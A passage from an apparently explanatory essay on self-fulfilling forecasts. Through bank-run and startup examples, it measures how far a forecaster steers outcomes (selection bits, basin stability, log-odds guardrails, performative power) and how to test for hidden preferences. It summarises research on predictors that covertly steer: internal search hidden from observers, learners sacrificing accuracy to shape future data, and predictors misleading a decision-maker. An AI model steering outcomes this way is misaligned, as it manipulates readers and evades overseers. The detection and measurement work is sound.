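The self-consistent forecasts are now 10%, 30% and 90%, with slopes of 0.76, 1.18 and 0.28. Refitting from 50% moves the forecast up, because announcing 50% produces a 54.8% chance of a run. The labels change if the newspaper instead forecasts the probability that the bank survives. Under the original reaction function, the self-consistent forecasts are then 90%, 40% and 10%, and the lowest number is now the worst outlook for the bank.

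Four procedures lead to a 10% chance of a run in the original case, if refitting starts at 50%. The table gives the chance of a run each procedure leads to when the case is changed in one way at a time.

| Procedure | Original case | Start moved to 70% | More nervous readers | Question about survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit until the forecast settles | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Print the lowest self-consistent number | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
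| Print the self-consistent forecast with the flattest slope | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Print the self-consistent forecast that is best for the bank | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Only the last procedure protects the bank in every column. The third might appeal to an engineer who wants forecasts that stay nearly accurate despite small errors. It doesn't depend on the starting forecast, so it appears to favour the bank until the readers become nervous and the flattest slope moves to 90%. The second also appears to favour the bank until someone rewords the question. A newspaper could use any of these rules without meaning to take sides, and a reader who sees only "10%" in the original case can't tell which one it used.

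Refitting gives the same result after relabelling partly because it starts from 50%, which means the same thing under either label. If the software always started from 30%, a question about a run would lead to a 10% chance of a run, while a question about survival would lead to a 90% chance of a run. Relabelling can also be used to check statistically whether a pattern of choices could be an accident.

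The test can only rule out explanations that someone has thought to check. Software that printed "10%" every time, without calculating anything, would match the second row of the table. Detecting this would require changing the lowest self-consistent forecast, say to 20%, and checking whether the printed number changed too. A procedure that passed every test on this list might still be choosing forecasts by some other property that happened to coincide with the bank's survival each time.

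### Does a ball in a valley optimize?

Many readers of Flint's essay objected that the definition is too broad because it includes things like a metal bar that is hot at one end. The bar's temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern, and does so again if someone reheats one spot. On this view, refitting is no more remarkable than the bar, and calling it optimization because it settles at 10% or 90% makes the term uninteresting.

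Flint accepts that a ball rolling into a valley is a weak optimizing system, and holds that systems differ in how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb. The ball recovers from a push, but a wall across the slope stops it. A capable robot would lift the ball over the wall. *Defining optimization*, a web page by researchers seeking a formal definition, also accepts that attractors are optimizers, but calls them "boring optimization" and treats agents as more interesting.

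One critic argued that the phrase about disturbances adds nothing to the definition, because a system that heads for its target from every state in the basin will still do so after a disturbance that leaves it in the basin. The critic also argued that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards the outcome it wants without knowing in advance which one it is in. This is a reason to give more weight to how the procedures fare with more nervous readers than to how they fare with a different starting forecast. Changing how readers react tests whether a procedure can get the same outcome in a world that works differently, which a large basin of starting forecasts for one set of readers does not show.

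By that standard, refitting is better than a ball at reaching accuracy but no better at saving the bank. With the nervous readers, it still arrives at an accurate forecast without any change to its method, but what happens to the bank depends on the readers. It is fair to call refitting an optimizer of accuracy with a limited range, since it fails when an audience overreacts strongly enough. We can't infer from its arrival at 10% that it was trying to prevent a run.

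Some philosophers who explain goals through attractors require more than Flint does. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as temporary attractors in the activity of a system that maintains itself. They count behaviour as truly goal-directed only if, among other things, the system starts an action in relation to a goal and compensates for disturbances or switches to other strategies. Refitting compensates for a changed forecast, but it has only one strategy and does not maintain itself, so on their account it presumably has no goal, even though it has attractors. That seems right for the newspaper's software, but it means that a procedure without a goal can move a bank's chance of a run from 50% to 10% or 90%.

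### When the predictor foresees the refitting

The revisions described so far took place in public, but Abram Demski, whose story about a prediction machine introduced many readers to the problem, later pointed out that they need not. Demski imagined a person who often does what the machine predicts and keeps asking it what they will do next. The predictions make the person a little more predictable, the machine learns the stronger pattern, and the person becomes more predictable still. Together they carry out a search that finds a fixed point, although neither is searching for one individually.

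If the machine learns to predict this process, even in part, it can "jump ahead". The newspaper that would start at 50% will print 41.0% straight away if its software predicts the first three revisions, or 10% if it predicts the first 12. The final forecast is the same as before, but the search took place inside the predictor. Demski added that this gives much weaker guarantees than a deliberate search for self-consistent forecasts, since a predictor may anticipate only some of the revisions.

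Moving the search inside the predictor also changes what outsiders can observe. With public refitting, readers see the forecast fall from 50% to 47.6% and then 44.6%, and a regulator who dislikes the direction can step in at any of a dozen announcements. A predictor that jumps ahead publishes only the last number. Its starting point still determines the result, but is now an internal estimate that outsiders can't see or disturb. To them, the predictor looks just like a rule that always publishes 10%. Changing the public's reaction can still distinguish the two, because with the nervous readers the predictor would jump to 90%.

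To jump ahead, the predictor needs some model of what it is about to say. One participant doubted that it would have one by default, since a predictor has to learn about itself by observation, as it does about everything else. Another answered that a crude model would be enough. If a predictor believes that the machine on the desk always announces the self-consistent forecast that leads to the most paperclips, it can work out which forecast that is and will announce it, because that is the accurate answer. Similarly, if a newspaper's software has learned from past issues that the paper prints the lowest self-consistent chance of a run, it will expect the paper to print 10%, so it will print 10% and be right. If past issues had printed the highest instead, it would print 90% and also be right.

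## Which baseline gives the number a meaning

So far the three self-consistent forecasts in the bank run have had equal weight, which gives a rule that prints the best one 1.58 bits of optimization power. The example doesn't require equal weights. A newspaper that stopped choosing among the forecasts might draw lots, go back to refitting its forecast to past results, or print nothing. The number of bits for announcing 10% is different against each of these baselines.

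Some practical checks help in comparing baselines. Ideally, the count would not change if someone split a forecast into near-duplicates that make no difference to the bank, or measured forecasts in odds instead of probabilities. The count should also stay finite, and people should be able to compute it without knowing the reaction function f. Besides the bank run, the calculations below use a reaction function from Heitzig, who does not count bits of optimization either.

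### Every outcome counted equally

The oldest version of the count gives each outcome the same probability. With two outcomes, a run and no run, a week without a run scores 1 bit. Announcing 10% scores 0.9 expected bits because it leaves a 90% chance of no run.

These figures depend on how someone chooses to list the outcomes. If the list has one entry for a run on each weekday and one for no run, a week without a run scores log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, even though the bank is no safer than it was with the shorter list.

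This baseline passes the last two checks, but only because it ignores the forecast. The number is finite for any finite list of outcomes, and anyone can compute it, since f does not appear in it. A bank's survival through the week counts for the same one bit even if no newspaper covers the bank. Equal weights make sense for a shuffled deck, where each card has the same chance of being on top. But most banks survive most weeks, so we learn little about what a newspaper did from a comparison with a world where runs are as common as quiet weeks.

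### Every self-consistent forecast weighted equally

Giving the self-consistent forecasts equal weights compares the newspaper with one that finds the same accurate forecasts and picks one at random. Against this baseline, the top-ranked forecast scores 1.58 bits. Expressing the forecasts as odds instead of probabilities doesn't change the score, because 10% and odds of 1 to 9 are the same forecast.

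Near-duplicates change the count. Suppose readers react slightly differently to forecasts of around 10%, so that 9% and 11% are both self-consistent and both attract nearby forecasts. Since f is continuous, there must be another self-consistent forecast between them, say at 10%, and the list grows to five: 9%, 10%, 11%, 60% and 90%. For someone who hopes for a run, 90% now scores log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits instead of 1.58, although that forecast and its effects have not changed. Treated as a group, the three low numbers score only log₂(5/3) = 0.74 bits, because the lottery would pick one of them three times out of five.

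Treating the three low forecasts as one restores the original figure, but someone then has to decide how close two forecasts must be to count as the same. That decision is easy for 9% and 11% but much harder for 10% and 25%.

The count is finite as long as the list is. If f(p) = p along a whole stretch, the list is infinitely long, and the best entry gets a positive weight only if the newspaper rounds its forecasts. Obtaining the list is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the people who ask for the forecast do not know f. Those people can compare a printed 10% with how often such banks suffer runs, but they learn only about f at 10%. If 60% and 90% would not have come true, the newspaper had no choice to make, and the selection bits are 0 instead of 1.58. Heitzig lists as an open question how to estimate the reaction to reports that nobody made, since outcomes follow only the actual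 report.

### Each forecast weighted by its basin

A newspaper without a selection rule may be more likely to refit its forecasts than to draw lots. In that case the basins of attraction supply the weights, and each forecast gets the probability that refitting from a random start would end there. Researchers who study power grids and other systems with several stable states already calculate this quantity, which they call basin stability. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, define it as

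S(A) = μ(B(A)).

Here A is a state that attracts its surroundings, B(A) is its basin, and μ is a probability distribution over the states a disturbance might push the system into. Heitzig and three coauthors use the measure to assess how likely a system is to recover from a disturbance, and do not apply it to forecasts.

Suppose the first forecast in the bank run is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of ending at each self-fulfilling forecast is then the width of its basin: 0.6 for 10%, 0.4 for 90% and 0 for 60%. The table shows how many bits each one gets under an ordering that ranks it first.

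| Forecast ranked first | Equal weights | Basin weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 1.58 | infinite |
| 90% | 1.58 | 1.32 |

Refitting would have reached 10% from 60% of the possible starts, so a rule that always chooses 10% scores lower against refitting than against a lottery. A rule that always chooses 90% scores higher than one that always chooses 10%, because it changes the outcome for 60% of the starts instead of 40%.

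The weights also affect how far each announcement seems to move the bank. With basin weights, the average chance of a run is 0.42, down from 0.533 with equal weights. The relative entropy from this average is 0.36 bits for an announcement of 10% and 0.74 bits for an announcement of 90%. With equal weights, the figures were 0.61 and 0.46 bits, so the choice of weights changes which announcement seems to move the bank further.

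A trader who profits from uncertainty might want a bank to hover at 60%, though few other people would. Under that trader's ordering, a rule that prints 60% scores infinitely many bits, because its baseline probability is 0. The score becomes finite if the newspaper rounds its forecasts. With whole percentages, rounding holds five of the 101 forecasts in place near 60%, and landing on one of them scores log₂(101/5) = 4.34 bits. With tenths of a percentage point, it holds five of 1,001 in place, and landing on one scores 7.65 bits. An infinite score is therefore good evidence that refitting did not produce the forecast, but it is a poor measure of the amount of steering. Under the ordering of someone who wants the bank to survive, 60% scores only 0.74 bits, the same as 10%, because refitting never ends anywhere between the two.

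The shares also depend on how random starts are drawn. Software often handles probabilities as log-odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for an even chance and rise by one each time the odds double. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. If starts are spread evenly in log-odds between 1% and 99%, then 54% of them lead to a forecast of 10% and 46% to a forecast of 90%, which changes the counts to 0.88 and 1.13 bits. If the range is 0.01% to 99.99% instead, the shares are 52% and 48%, and they approach one half each as the range widens further.

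Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, treat the distribution of starts as prior knowledge about the system, and point out that disturbances often cluster around the attracting states. This would matter a great deal for a newspaper that begins each year with last year's forecast. If that forecast was near 90% and the new start is between 80% and 100%, refitting always ends at 90%. Someone who hopes for a run would then assign zero bits to a forecast of 90%, and someone who wants the bank to survive would assign infinitely many to a forecast of 10%. A uniform distribution is only a guess without a record of where the forecaster starts.

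Near-duplicate forecasts distort this baseline less than they distort equal weights. If 10% splits into 9%, 10% and 11%, refitting from below 60% still ends at a low forecast, so the low forecasts keep their 0.74 bits as a group and 90% keeps its 1.32. But choosing exactly 9% scores higher, at log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, because only starts below 10% lead to it.

Schultz and colleagues estimate basin shares by simulation. They draw N random starts, follow each one until its end state is clear, and count how many reach the state in question. The standard error for a share S is √(S(1 − S)/N), however many variables the system has. With 100 starts, a share of 60% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the corresponding 0.74 bits have an error of about 0.12. Detecting a rarely reached state takes at least on the order of 1/S starts, and no finite sample can distinguish a basin of zero width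 from a very narrow one. In one system they tested, every neighbourhood of one basin contains pieces of the others, and the estimates varied by up to 50% with the precision of the arithmetic. This problem doesn't arise in the bank run, where the border is a single point.

But a simulation of this kind needs f, which outsiders don't have. They could only observe real refitting, and a newspaper can't replay the same bank from 100 different first forecasts. It could try different first forecasts on similar banks, but this would send some of them towards a 90% chance of a run.

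### Comparison with no answer

A newspaper or an oracle can also decline to make a forecast. The bank-run example has no value for this case, but a similar example by Heitzig does. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. If the oracle announces a probability p, the actual probability of success is

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

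The self-consistent answers are 10%, 80% and 90%. Refitting leads to 10% from any start below 80%, and to 90% from any start above it. If the oracle declines to answer, the startup has a 40% chance of success. If the oracle announces 40%, the founder and her investors react to the number and the chance falls to 31%.

The shift in log-odds is a simple measure of how much an answer changes the chance of success. At 40% the odds of success are 2 to 3, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, which is 13.5 times as high. Announcing 90% therefore shifts the log-odds by log₂ 13.5 = 3.75 bits. Announcing 10% divides the odds by six, a shift of −2.58 bits, and announcing 80% multiplies them by six.

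These bits differ from bits of optimization, although both are base-2 logarithms. If the baseline is giving no answer, success has a probability of 0.4 and counts as −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits of optimization, while failure counts as zero, so no announcement can produce more than 1.32 expected bits. A log-odds shift has no upper limit. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 99% adds 3.46 bits of log-odds but only 0.12 expected bits of optimization. A log-odds shift can also be negative, so it distinguishes an answer that hurts the founder from one that helps her.

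In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of comparison as a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event H. Before the system releases an answer, its Predictor estimates the log-odds of H with the answer and without it. The guardrail withholds the answer if it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α.

Suppose the harmful event is the startup's failure and α is one bit. The guardrail would block an announcement of 10%, which raises the log-odds of failure by 2.58 bits, and would allow 80% or 90%. If instead the startup makes something dangerous and the harmful event is its success, the guardrail would block 80% and 90% and allow 10%. The designers' definition of harm thus specifies which outcome is worse, as an ordering does in a count of optimization.

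A limit on each answer does not limit the combined effect of many answers. Suppose a harm has a 1% probability, and ten answers each add half a bit toward it. If their effects accumulate, the odds of the harm rise by a factor of 32, which brings its probability to about 24%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the system's answers as a whole, and they compare those answers with a policy of never answering.

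On a log-odds scale, a rise from 0.001% to 0.006% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%, since both multiply the odds by six. This makes log-odds well suited to a guardrail against rare catastrophes, though the founder would probably care more about percentage points.

The measure becomes infinite if the harm cannot happen without an answer. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues choose a small number ε, then raise any probability below ε to ε and lower any above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. If an answer raises the chance of harm from 0 to 1%, the measured increase is 3.33 bits if ε is one in a thousand and 13.3 bits if ε is one in a million. For harms of this kind, the number depends mainly on ε.

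Comparing the chosen forecast with giving no answer involves no other forecasts, so near-duplicates don't affect the result. The comparison also doesn't need a distribution of starts, and an outsider has a better chance of computing it. If a forecast is self-consistent, the announced number is already the probability that follows the announcement, so the outsider only needs to estimate the probability when the oracle gives no answer. The oracle could provide data for this estimate by declining to answer for a random sample of similar startups. If 40 out of 100 succeeded, the estimate would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the shift of 3.75 bits would have a standard error of about 0.3 bits.

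It may still be unclear what counts as no answer. If a newspaper rates every bank in town except one, readers may treat the omission as bad news, but they wouldn't notice it if the newspaper never rated banks. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding carries its own risks. In the bank-run example, if no answer led to a 60% chance of a run, announcing 10% would lower the log-odds of a run by 3.75 bits. If no answer led to a 20% chance, announcing 10% would lower them by only 1.17 bits. The difference between announcing 10% and announcing 90% is 6.34 bits in both cases, because the no-answer probability only sets the zero point.

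### Performative power

Economists and regulators have a related problem with large online platforms, which can change what people do by changing how they rank or recommend things. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this ability that uses neither bits nor an ordering. Let z(u) be the data of participant u as things stand, and zₐ(u) the data the same participant would have if the firm took action a. Performative power is

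P = sup over a of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), zₐ(u))].

In words, it is the largest average distance that any available action would move people from where they are. (The supremum, sup, is the maximum if there is one.) *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the measure to traffic forecasts, where it describes how much a platform could change traffic patterns by changing its published predictions.

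For the bank run, we can treat banks as the participants, take each bank's chance of a run as its data, and measure distance in probability. If the newspaper now prints 10%, it could raise the chance of a run by 0.8 by printing 90% instead, so its performative power over the self-consistent forecasts is 0.8. If it now prints 60%, it could change the chance by at most 0.5. For the startup, performative power over the self-consistent forecasts is also 0.5 if the oracle currently gives no answer. It rises to 0.55 if the oracle may also make inaccurate announcements, because announcing 100% leads to a 95% chance of success.

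Performative power is easier to estimate than selection bits. An investigator doesn't need to know what the firm wants, how it pursues it or whether it succeeds. The measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on the firm's power. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the effect of display position on what people view, which other researchers have measured on several platforms. But because the definition doesn't include the firm's aims, the measure can't show whether the firm uses its power. A newspaper that draws lots and one that always protects the bank have the same performative power if they start from the same state and have the same forecasts to choose from.

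The paper also separates learning from steering, and the bank run illustrates the difference. Suppose the newspaper has been printing 90% and runs have followed 90% of the time. Judged on those past cases, a forecast of 10% has an expected quadratic score of −0.46, against 0.82 for a forecast of 90%. But once the newspaper prints 10%, the chance of a run falls to 10%, and that forecast's expected score rises to 0.82. The entire improvement of 1.28 comes from steering. A newspaper that only learned from past cases would keep printing 90%. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering, provided that small changes in people's data cause only small changes in the firm's loss.

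### Matching the baseline to the question

An editor who wants to know what a preference adds to a lottery among accurate forecasts should weight those forecasts equally, after merging near-duplicates. An engineer who suspects that a forecasting system does something ordinary refitting would not do should use basin weights, with starting points taken from the system's own records. A regulator deciding whether a forecast may appear at all needs to compare it with giving no answer. Performative power is more useful for deciding which forecasters to watch, since it applies even to those that have not yet steered anything. Counting outcomes equally suits none of these purposes unless the outcomes would be equally likely by default.

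The comparison with no answer includes the effect of giving any answer at all, so it can mislead someone interested in selection. If 90% were the only self-consistent answer to the founder's question, announcing it would still shift her log-odds by 3.75 bits, even though the oracle would have had nothing to choose. With three self-consistent answers, we can divide the shift into the change from no answer to the average result of an oracle without a preference, and the further change from picking 90%.

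| What an oracle without a preference would do | Average chance of success | Shift from answering | Shift from picking 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw lots among the three answers | 0.60 | +1.17 | +2.58 |
| Refit from a uniform random start | 0.26 | −0.92 | +4.68 |
| Refit from 40%, the no-answer chance | 0.10 | −2.58 | +6.34 |

Each row adds up to 3.75 bits, apart from rounding. An oracle that chose at random would raise the founder's chances on average, while one that refitted from 40% would always end at 10% and leave her worse off than if she had not asked. The credit or blame a rule deserves for picking 90% therefore ranges from 2.58 to 6.34 bits, depending on what the oracle would have done without it.

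## What chance or an arbitrary tie-break would produce

A newspaper that picks at random from its self-consistent forecasts isn't steering the outcome, but it usually scores more than zero bits. In the bank run, with equal weights and an ordering that favours the bank's survival, a random pick scores 1.58 bits a third of the time, 0.58 bits a third of the time and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.72 bits. A newspaper that always prints 60% scores 0.58 bits, which is below that average, so its score doesn't show that it is steering towards safety.

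The same calculation works for any number of forecasts. If n forecasts have equal weight and none tie, the kth best scores log₂(n/k) bits. A random pick is equally likely to have any rank k, so its average score is

log₂ n − (1/n) log₂(n!),

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

| Number of forecasts | Average bits of a random pick | Bits of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
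| 3 | 0.72 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 6.64 |

By Stirling's approximation, log₂(n!) is close to n log₂ n − n log₂ e for large n. The average therefore approaches log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits, as the list grows.

A lottery scores at least b bits with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ, because its pick has to be among the best n/2ᵇ forecasts. This bound also holds for unequal weights, as long as the pick follows the same weights as the baseline. For example, refitting from a uniform random start reaches 10% with probability 0.6 and scores 0.74 bits when it does, so it averages 0.44 bits without any preference for the bank.

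A rule that picks the 10% forecast beats the lottery's average by 0.86 bits, but the lottery picks that forecast one time in three. A single pick has a 5% or lower probability of occurring by chance only if it scores at least 4.3 bits, which requires at least 20 equally weighted forecasts.

The bound does not apply to totals over many banks. Across 20 banks like the one in the example, a newspaper that draws lots averages 14.5 bits out of a possible 31.7, but if the bound applied, a score of 14.5 bits would happen only about once in 23,000 tries. For totals, one has to work out how often chance would produce a total at least as high and convert that probability into bits.

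### The tie in the bank run

Under the quadratic score, the self-consistent forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82, while 60% scores 0.52. A newspaper that chose among them to get the highest score, the motive that worries Heitzig, would rule out 60% but have no reason to prefer 10% over 90% or the reverse.

Ranking the three forecasts by score, as the stated objective requires, narrows them to two and accounts for log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. Using the tie-break to choose between those two, one with a 10% chance of a run and the other with a 90% chance, adds log₂ 2 = 1 bit, for a total of 1.58 bits.

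If the newspaper breaks the tie by tossing a coin, it averages 0.79 bits in the ordering that favours the bank's survival. Picking at random among all three forecasts averages 0.72 bits, so choosing by score adds only 0.07 bits. It also lowers the average chance of a run from 53.3% to 50%.

Software usually breaks ties without randomness. A program that checks forecasts from 0% upwards, and replaces its current best only when it finds a higher score, will print 10%. If it checks from 100% downwards, it will print 90%. Replacing "higher" with "at least as high" reverses both results. A programmer could make any of these choices without thinking about banks, and tiny rounding errors could override them.

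The tie is fragile. It exists because the quadratic score treats a run and its absence alike, and 10% and 90% are equally far from 50%. If the upper forecast were 89%, it would score 0.804, and the score alone would select 10%. If it were 91%, it would score 0.836, and the score alone would select a 91% chance of a run. In both cases the score would account for all 1.58 bits, even though the two scores would differ by only about 0.016. Scoring rules that treat the two outcomes differently can also break the tie.

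### Orderings that fit the result afterwards

A critic who chooses the ordering after seeing the forecast can always pick one that ranks that forecast best. *Defining optimization* does not consider this freedom a serious problem, but says a good definition should clear it up.

If a critic would have been willing to use any of m orderings, the count in bits can be corrected by subtracting log₂ m from the best score. In each ordering, a random pick scores b bits or more with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵇ, so the chance that it does so in at least one of them is at most m × 2⁻ᵇ. The subtraction restores the original bound of 2⁻ᵇ. If the critic could have named any of the three forecasts as the newspaper's favourite, the deduction is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, which leaves a single pick with 0 bits, as Yudkowsky's test of description length did.

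If the critic had only two suspicions, that the newspaper favours the safest forecast or the riskiest, the deduction is 1 bit and 0.58 bits remain. That corresponds to a probability of two in three, the chance that a random pick lands on one of the two extremes. The critic can also give the orderings unequal shares of suspicion. The deduction for an ordering with share w is −log₂ w bits, so it might be half a bit for the ordering the critic most suspects and ten bits for a far-fetched one. The shares must add up to no more than 1, and the critic must fix them before seeing the forecast.

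MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, faced the same problem with a different measure. They ask how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. A random chooser therefore scores zero, unlike in the count of selection bits. In one of their examples, a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The measure comes to 0.28 bits per decision, and to 1 bit if the mouse always goes towards the cheese. (They use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.)

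They note that any such measure needs some protection against made-up goals that fit an agent's behaviour too closely. Their measure lets the investigator define goals over the consequences of actions rather than the actions themselves. This matters for forecasts because a newspaper that always prints the smallest available number is perfectly goal-directed with respect to the numbers it prints, regardless of what happens to the banks.

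Experiments by MacDermott and colleagues show how much difference a fitted goal can make. An agent crosses a small grid towards a goal area while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The researchers measured the agent's goal-directedness towards the reward they had set, and then towards whatever goal a neural network found to fit its behaviour best. An agent that acted optimally for the largest goal area scored 27 bits for the set reward and 51 for the fitted goal. In another experiment, an agent that chose at random a tenth of the time scored 3.5 bits for the set reward and 38 for the fitted goal. When the agent chose at random nine times out of ten, both scores were close to zero.

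MacDermott and colleagues explain the first gap by the agent's habit of heading for the nearest part of the goal area, which a narrower goal describes better. That is reasonable, but the higher figure isn't reduced to account for the many goals the network could have fitted. They mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative. An investigator who can't count the goals could also fit one to half of the agent's choices and test it on the other half.

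Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. Wanting to win a tennis match and wanting to win it by a certain margin might count as one goal or two. Preferring predictable outcomes and avoiding forecasts near 50% might also count as one or two, so critics may disagree about m. This objection is strong for a single pick among three forecasts, where subtracting one more bit removes most of the score. It is weaker for long records, because doubling the number of orderings still subtracts only one bit.

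### A test over 20 questions

If 20 banks each have two self-consistent forecasts, drawing lots would select the lower forecast for all 20 about once in a million tries. A preference for safe banks would select it every time, but so would a convention of always printing the smallest number. A long record of lower forecasts can therefore rule out luck, but it can't be used to distinguish the preference from the convention.

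To tell the convention from the suspected preference, testers need questions on which the two lead to different forecasts. For example, they might suspect that a forecaster prefers predictable outcomes, which earn higher scores. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a preference undesirable even if the forecaster is otherwise roughly accurate. The following test is an illustration and does not come from their paper.

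The readers in this test react only to whether the announced chance of a run is at least 50%. For ten of the banks, the actual chance is 10% if the announcement is below 50%, and 60% otherwise. For the other ten, it is 40% or 90%. Each bank therefore has exactly two self-consistent forecasts. A continuous reaction function would normally add a third between them. Within each group, half the questions ask for the chance of a run and half for the chance that the bank survives.

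| Possible chances of a run | Question about | Smallest number | More predictable outcome | Safer bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 60% | a run | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% or 60% | survival | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| 40% or 90% | a run | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| 40% or 90% | survival | 10% | 10% | 60% |

Each row stands for five questions, and the last three columns give the number each rule would print. Any two of these rules agree on ten questions and disagree on the other ten. Software that always prints the smallest number, or always protects the bank, therefore picks the more predictable outcome ten times out of 20. A forecaster that prefers predictable outcomes picks the more predictable one all 20 times.

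Tossing a coin for each question would also pick the more predictable outcome ten times on average. It would do so 15 times or more in 21,700 of the 1,048,576 equally likely sequences, a probability of 0.021, or 5.6 bits. Adding up the bits from the separate questions would instead give at least 15. The probability of 14 or more is 0.058, so 15 is the lowest count that chance reaches less than 5% of the time.

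An imperfect convention causes false alarms no more often than a coin flip does. If the software prints the smallest number only 80% of the time, independently on each question, it still picks the more predictable outcome ten times on average, and its count varies less than the coin's. Refitting doesn't raise the false alarm rate above the coin's either. From a uniform random start, it reaches each forecast half the time, and if every draft starts at 30%, it produces exactly ten matches.

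The probability of 0.021 is correct only if the choices are independent, which the table alone doesn't guarantee. The first and last rows offer the same two numbers, 10% and 60%, and the middle rows both offer 40% and 90%. A program with an arbitrary but fixed response to each pair would make only two choices, and would have a one in four chance of matching the preference on all 20 questions. Testers should therefore vary the percentages so that no two questions offer the same pair.

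They should also say in advance which preference they are looking for. If they check all three rules and report the best match, the 1.58-bit deduction reduces 5.6 bits to 4.0, or a probability of about 6%. A low count is weak evidence that there is no preference. A forecaster that picks the more predictable outcome 80% of the time has an 80% chance of reaching 15 matches, but one that picks it 70% of the time has only a 42% chance.

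The measure from MacDermott and colleagues gives a lower figure for the same record. Exactly 15 matches best fits a forecaster that follows its preference 75% of the time. Assuming this predicts the record better than assuming coin tosses by 0.19 bits per question, or 3.8 bits in total, which makes the record 13.7 times as likely. Someone who gave such a preference a 1% chance, and otherwise expected coin tosses, should raise that chance to about 12%.

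This measure also needs a long record. After a single question, the best-fitting rate is either 0% or 100%, so the estimate is a full bit whichever forecast the newspaper prints. The measure gives a forecaster that always picks the less predictable outcome the same score as one that always picks the more predictable outcome. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make such a score negative.

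### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether simple learning systems change the data they will later have to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would follow it more often than chance.

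In one test, a learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best honest prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner can accept an extra squared error of about 0.25 now to get a smaller error later. Learners that only adjusted their predictions after each error almost never did this.

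Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often gave up accuracy now for accuracy later, even though the scoring had not changed. Bengio and colleagues' ban on rewarding a predictor for its effects also covers this kind of selection, since developers may not choose among saved versions based on their errors after deployment.

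In another test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round but raises it by a whole point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should never cooperate. Ordinary learners passed this test too, but those in large populations often failed.

Krueger and colleagues also ran a version in which cooperating does not lower the agent's reward in the current round. An agent that considers only the current round is then indifferent, so a tie-break decides its move, though the move still changes the next round's reward by a point. This version is the closest of their experiments to the choice between 10% and 90% in the bank run. They used it as a baseline to separate a systematic bias towards cooperation from randomness and problems in training.

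One of their results shows why consistent behaviour can mislead. Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward of each move from past experience, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, with no selection among learners. They had started the agent in a cooperative state with one artificial memory of a bad round; without that start, it always learned not to cooperate. An agent that tends to repeat itself usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, so its estimates credit the current move with a reward that the previous one earned. An observer who saw only one of those ten runs might conclude that the agent was planning ahead.

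Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. But in small populations with the most frequent replacement, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy also failed in a simulated news service, where a program predicted which articles users would click. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests more. The extra change appeared only among programs that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak forecasters might miss it.

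In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) had a simulated decision-maker choose among eight actions after reading predictions of what each would lead to. The predictors were trained to account for their effect on the choice. They learned to steer the decision-maker towards actions with more predictable results, and became less accurate about the actions overall. The decision-maker's benefit levelled off earlier and lower than when predictors competed for accuracy in a zero-sum game. A preference for predictable outcomes can therefore develop when training rewards it. But these predictors steered through inaccurate forecasts, so the results don't show how they would choose among accurate ones.

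No published experiment seems to have given a language-model forecaster several self-consistent forecasts and counted which ones it chose, but recent work measures language models' goals in other tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose behaviour held up when researchers changed its environment without making the task harder. However, irrelevant cues that looked like goals could influence the agent. A forecaster might similarly respond to an alarming word in a question about a bank, so testers would need to balance the wording as well as the numbers.

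A lack of ability could also be mistaken for a preference. In the 20-question test, a forecaster that couldn't find the 90% forecast would look as if it preferred 40%, so it should first have to list both self-consistent forecasts for each bank. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has, and reports that most of the models it tested on four tasks were not fully goal-directed.

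## Selection rules compared on the same example

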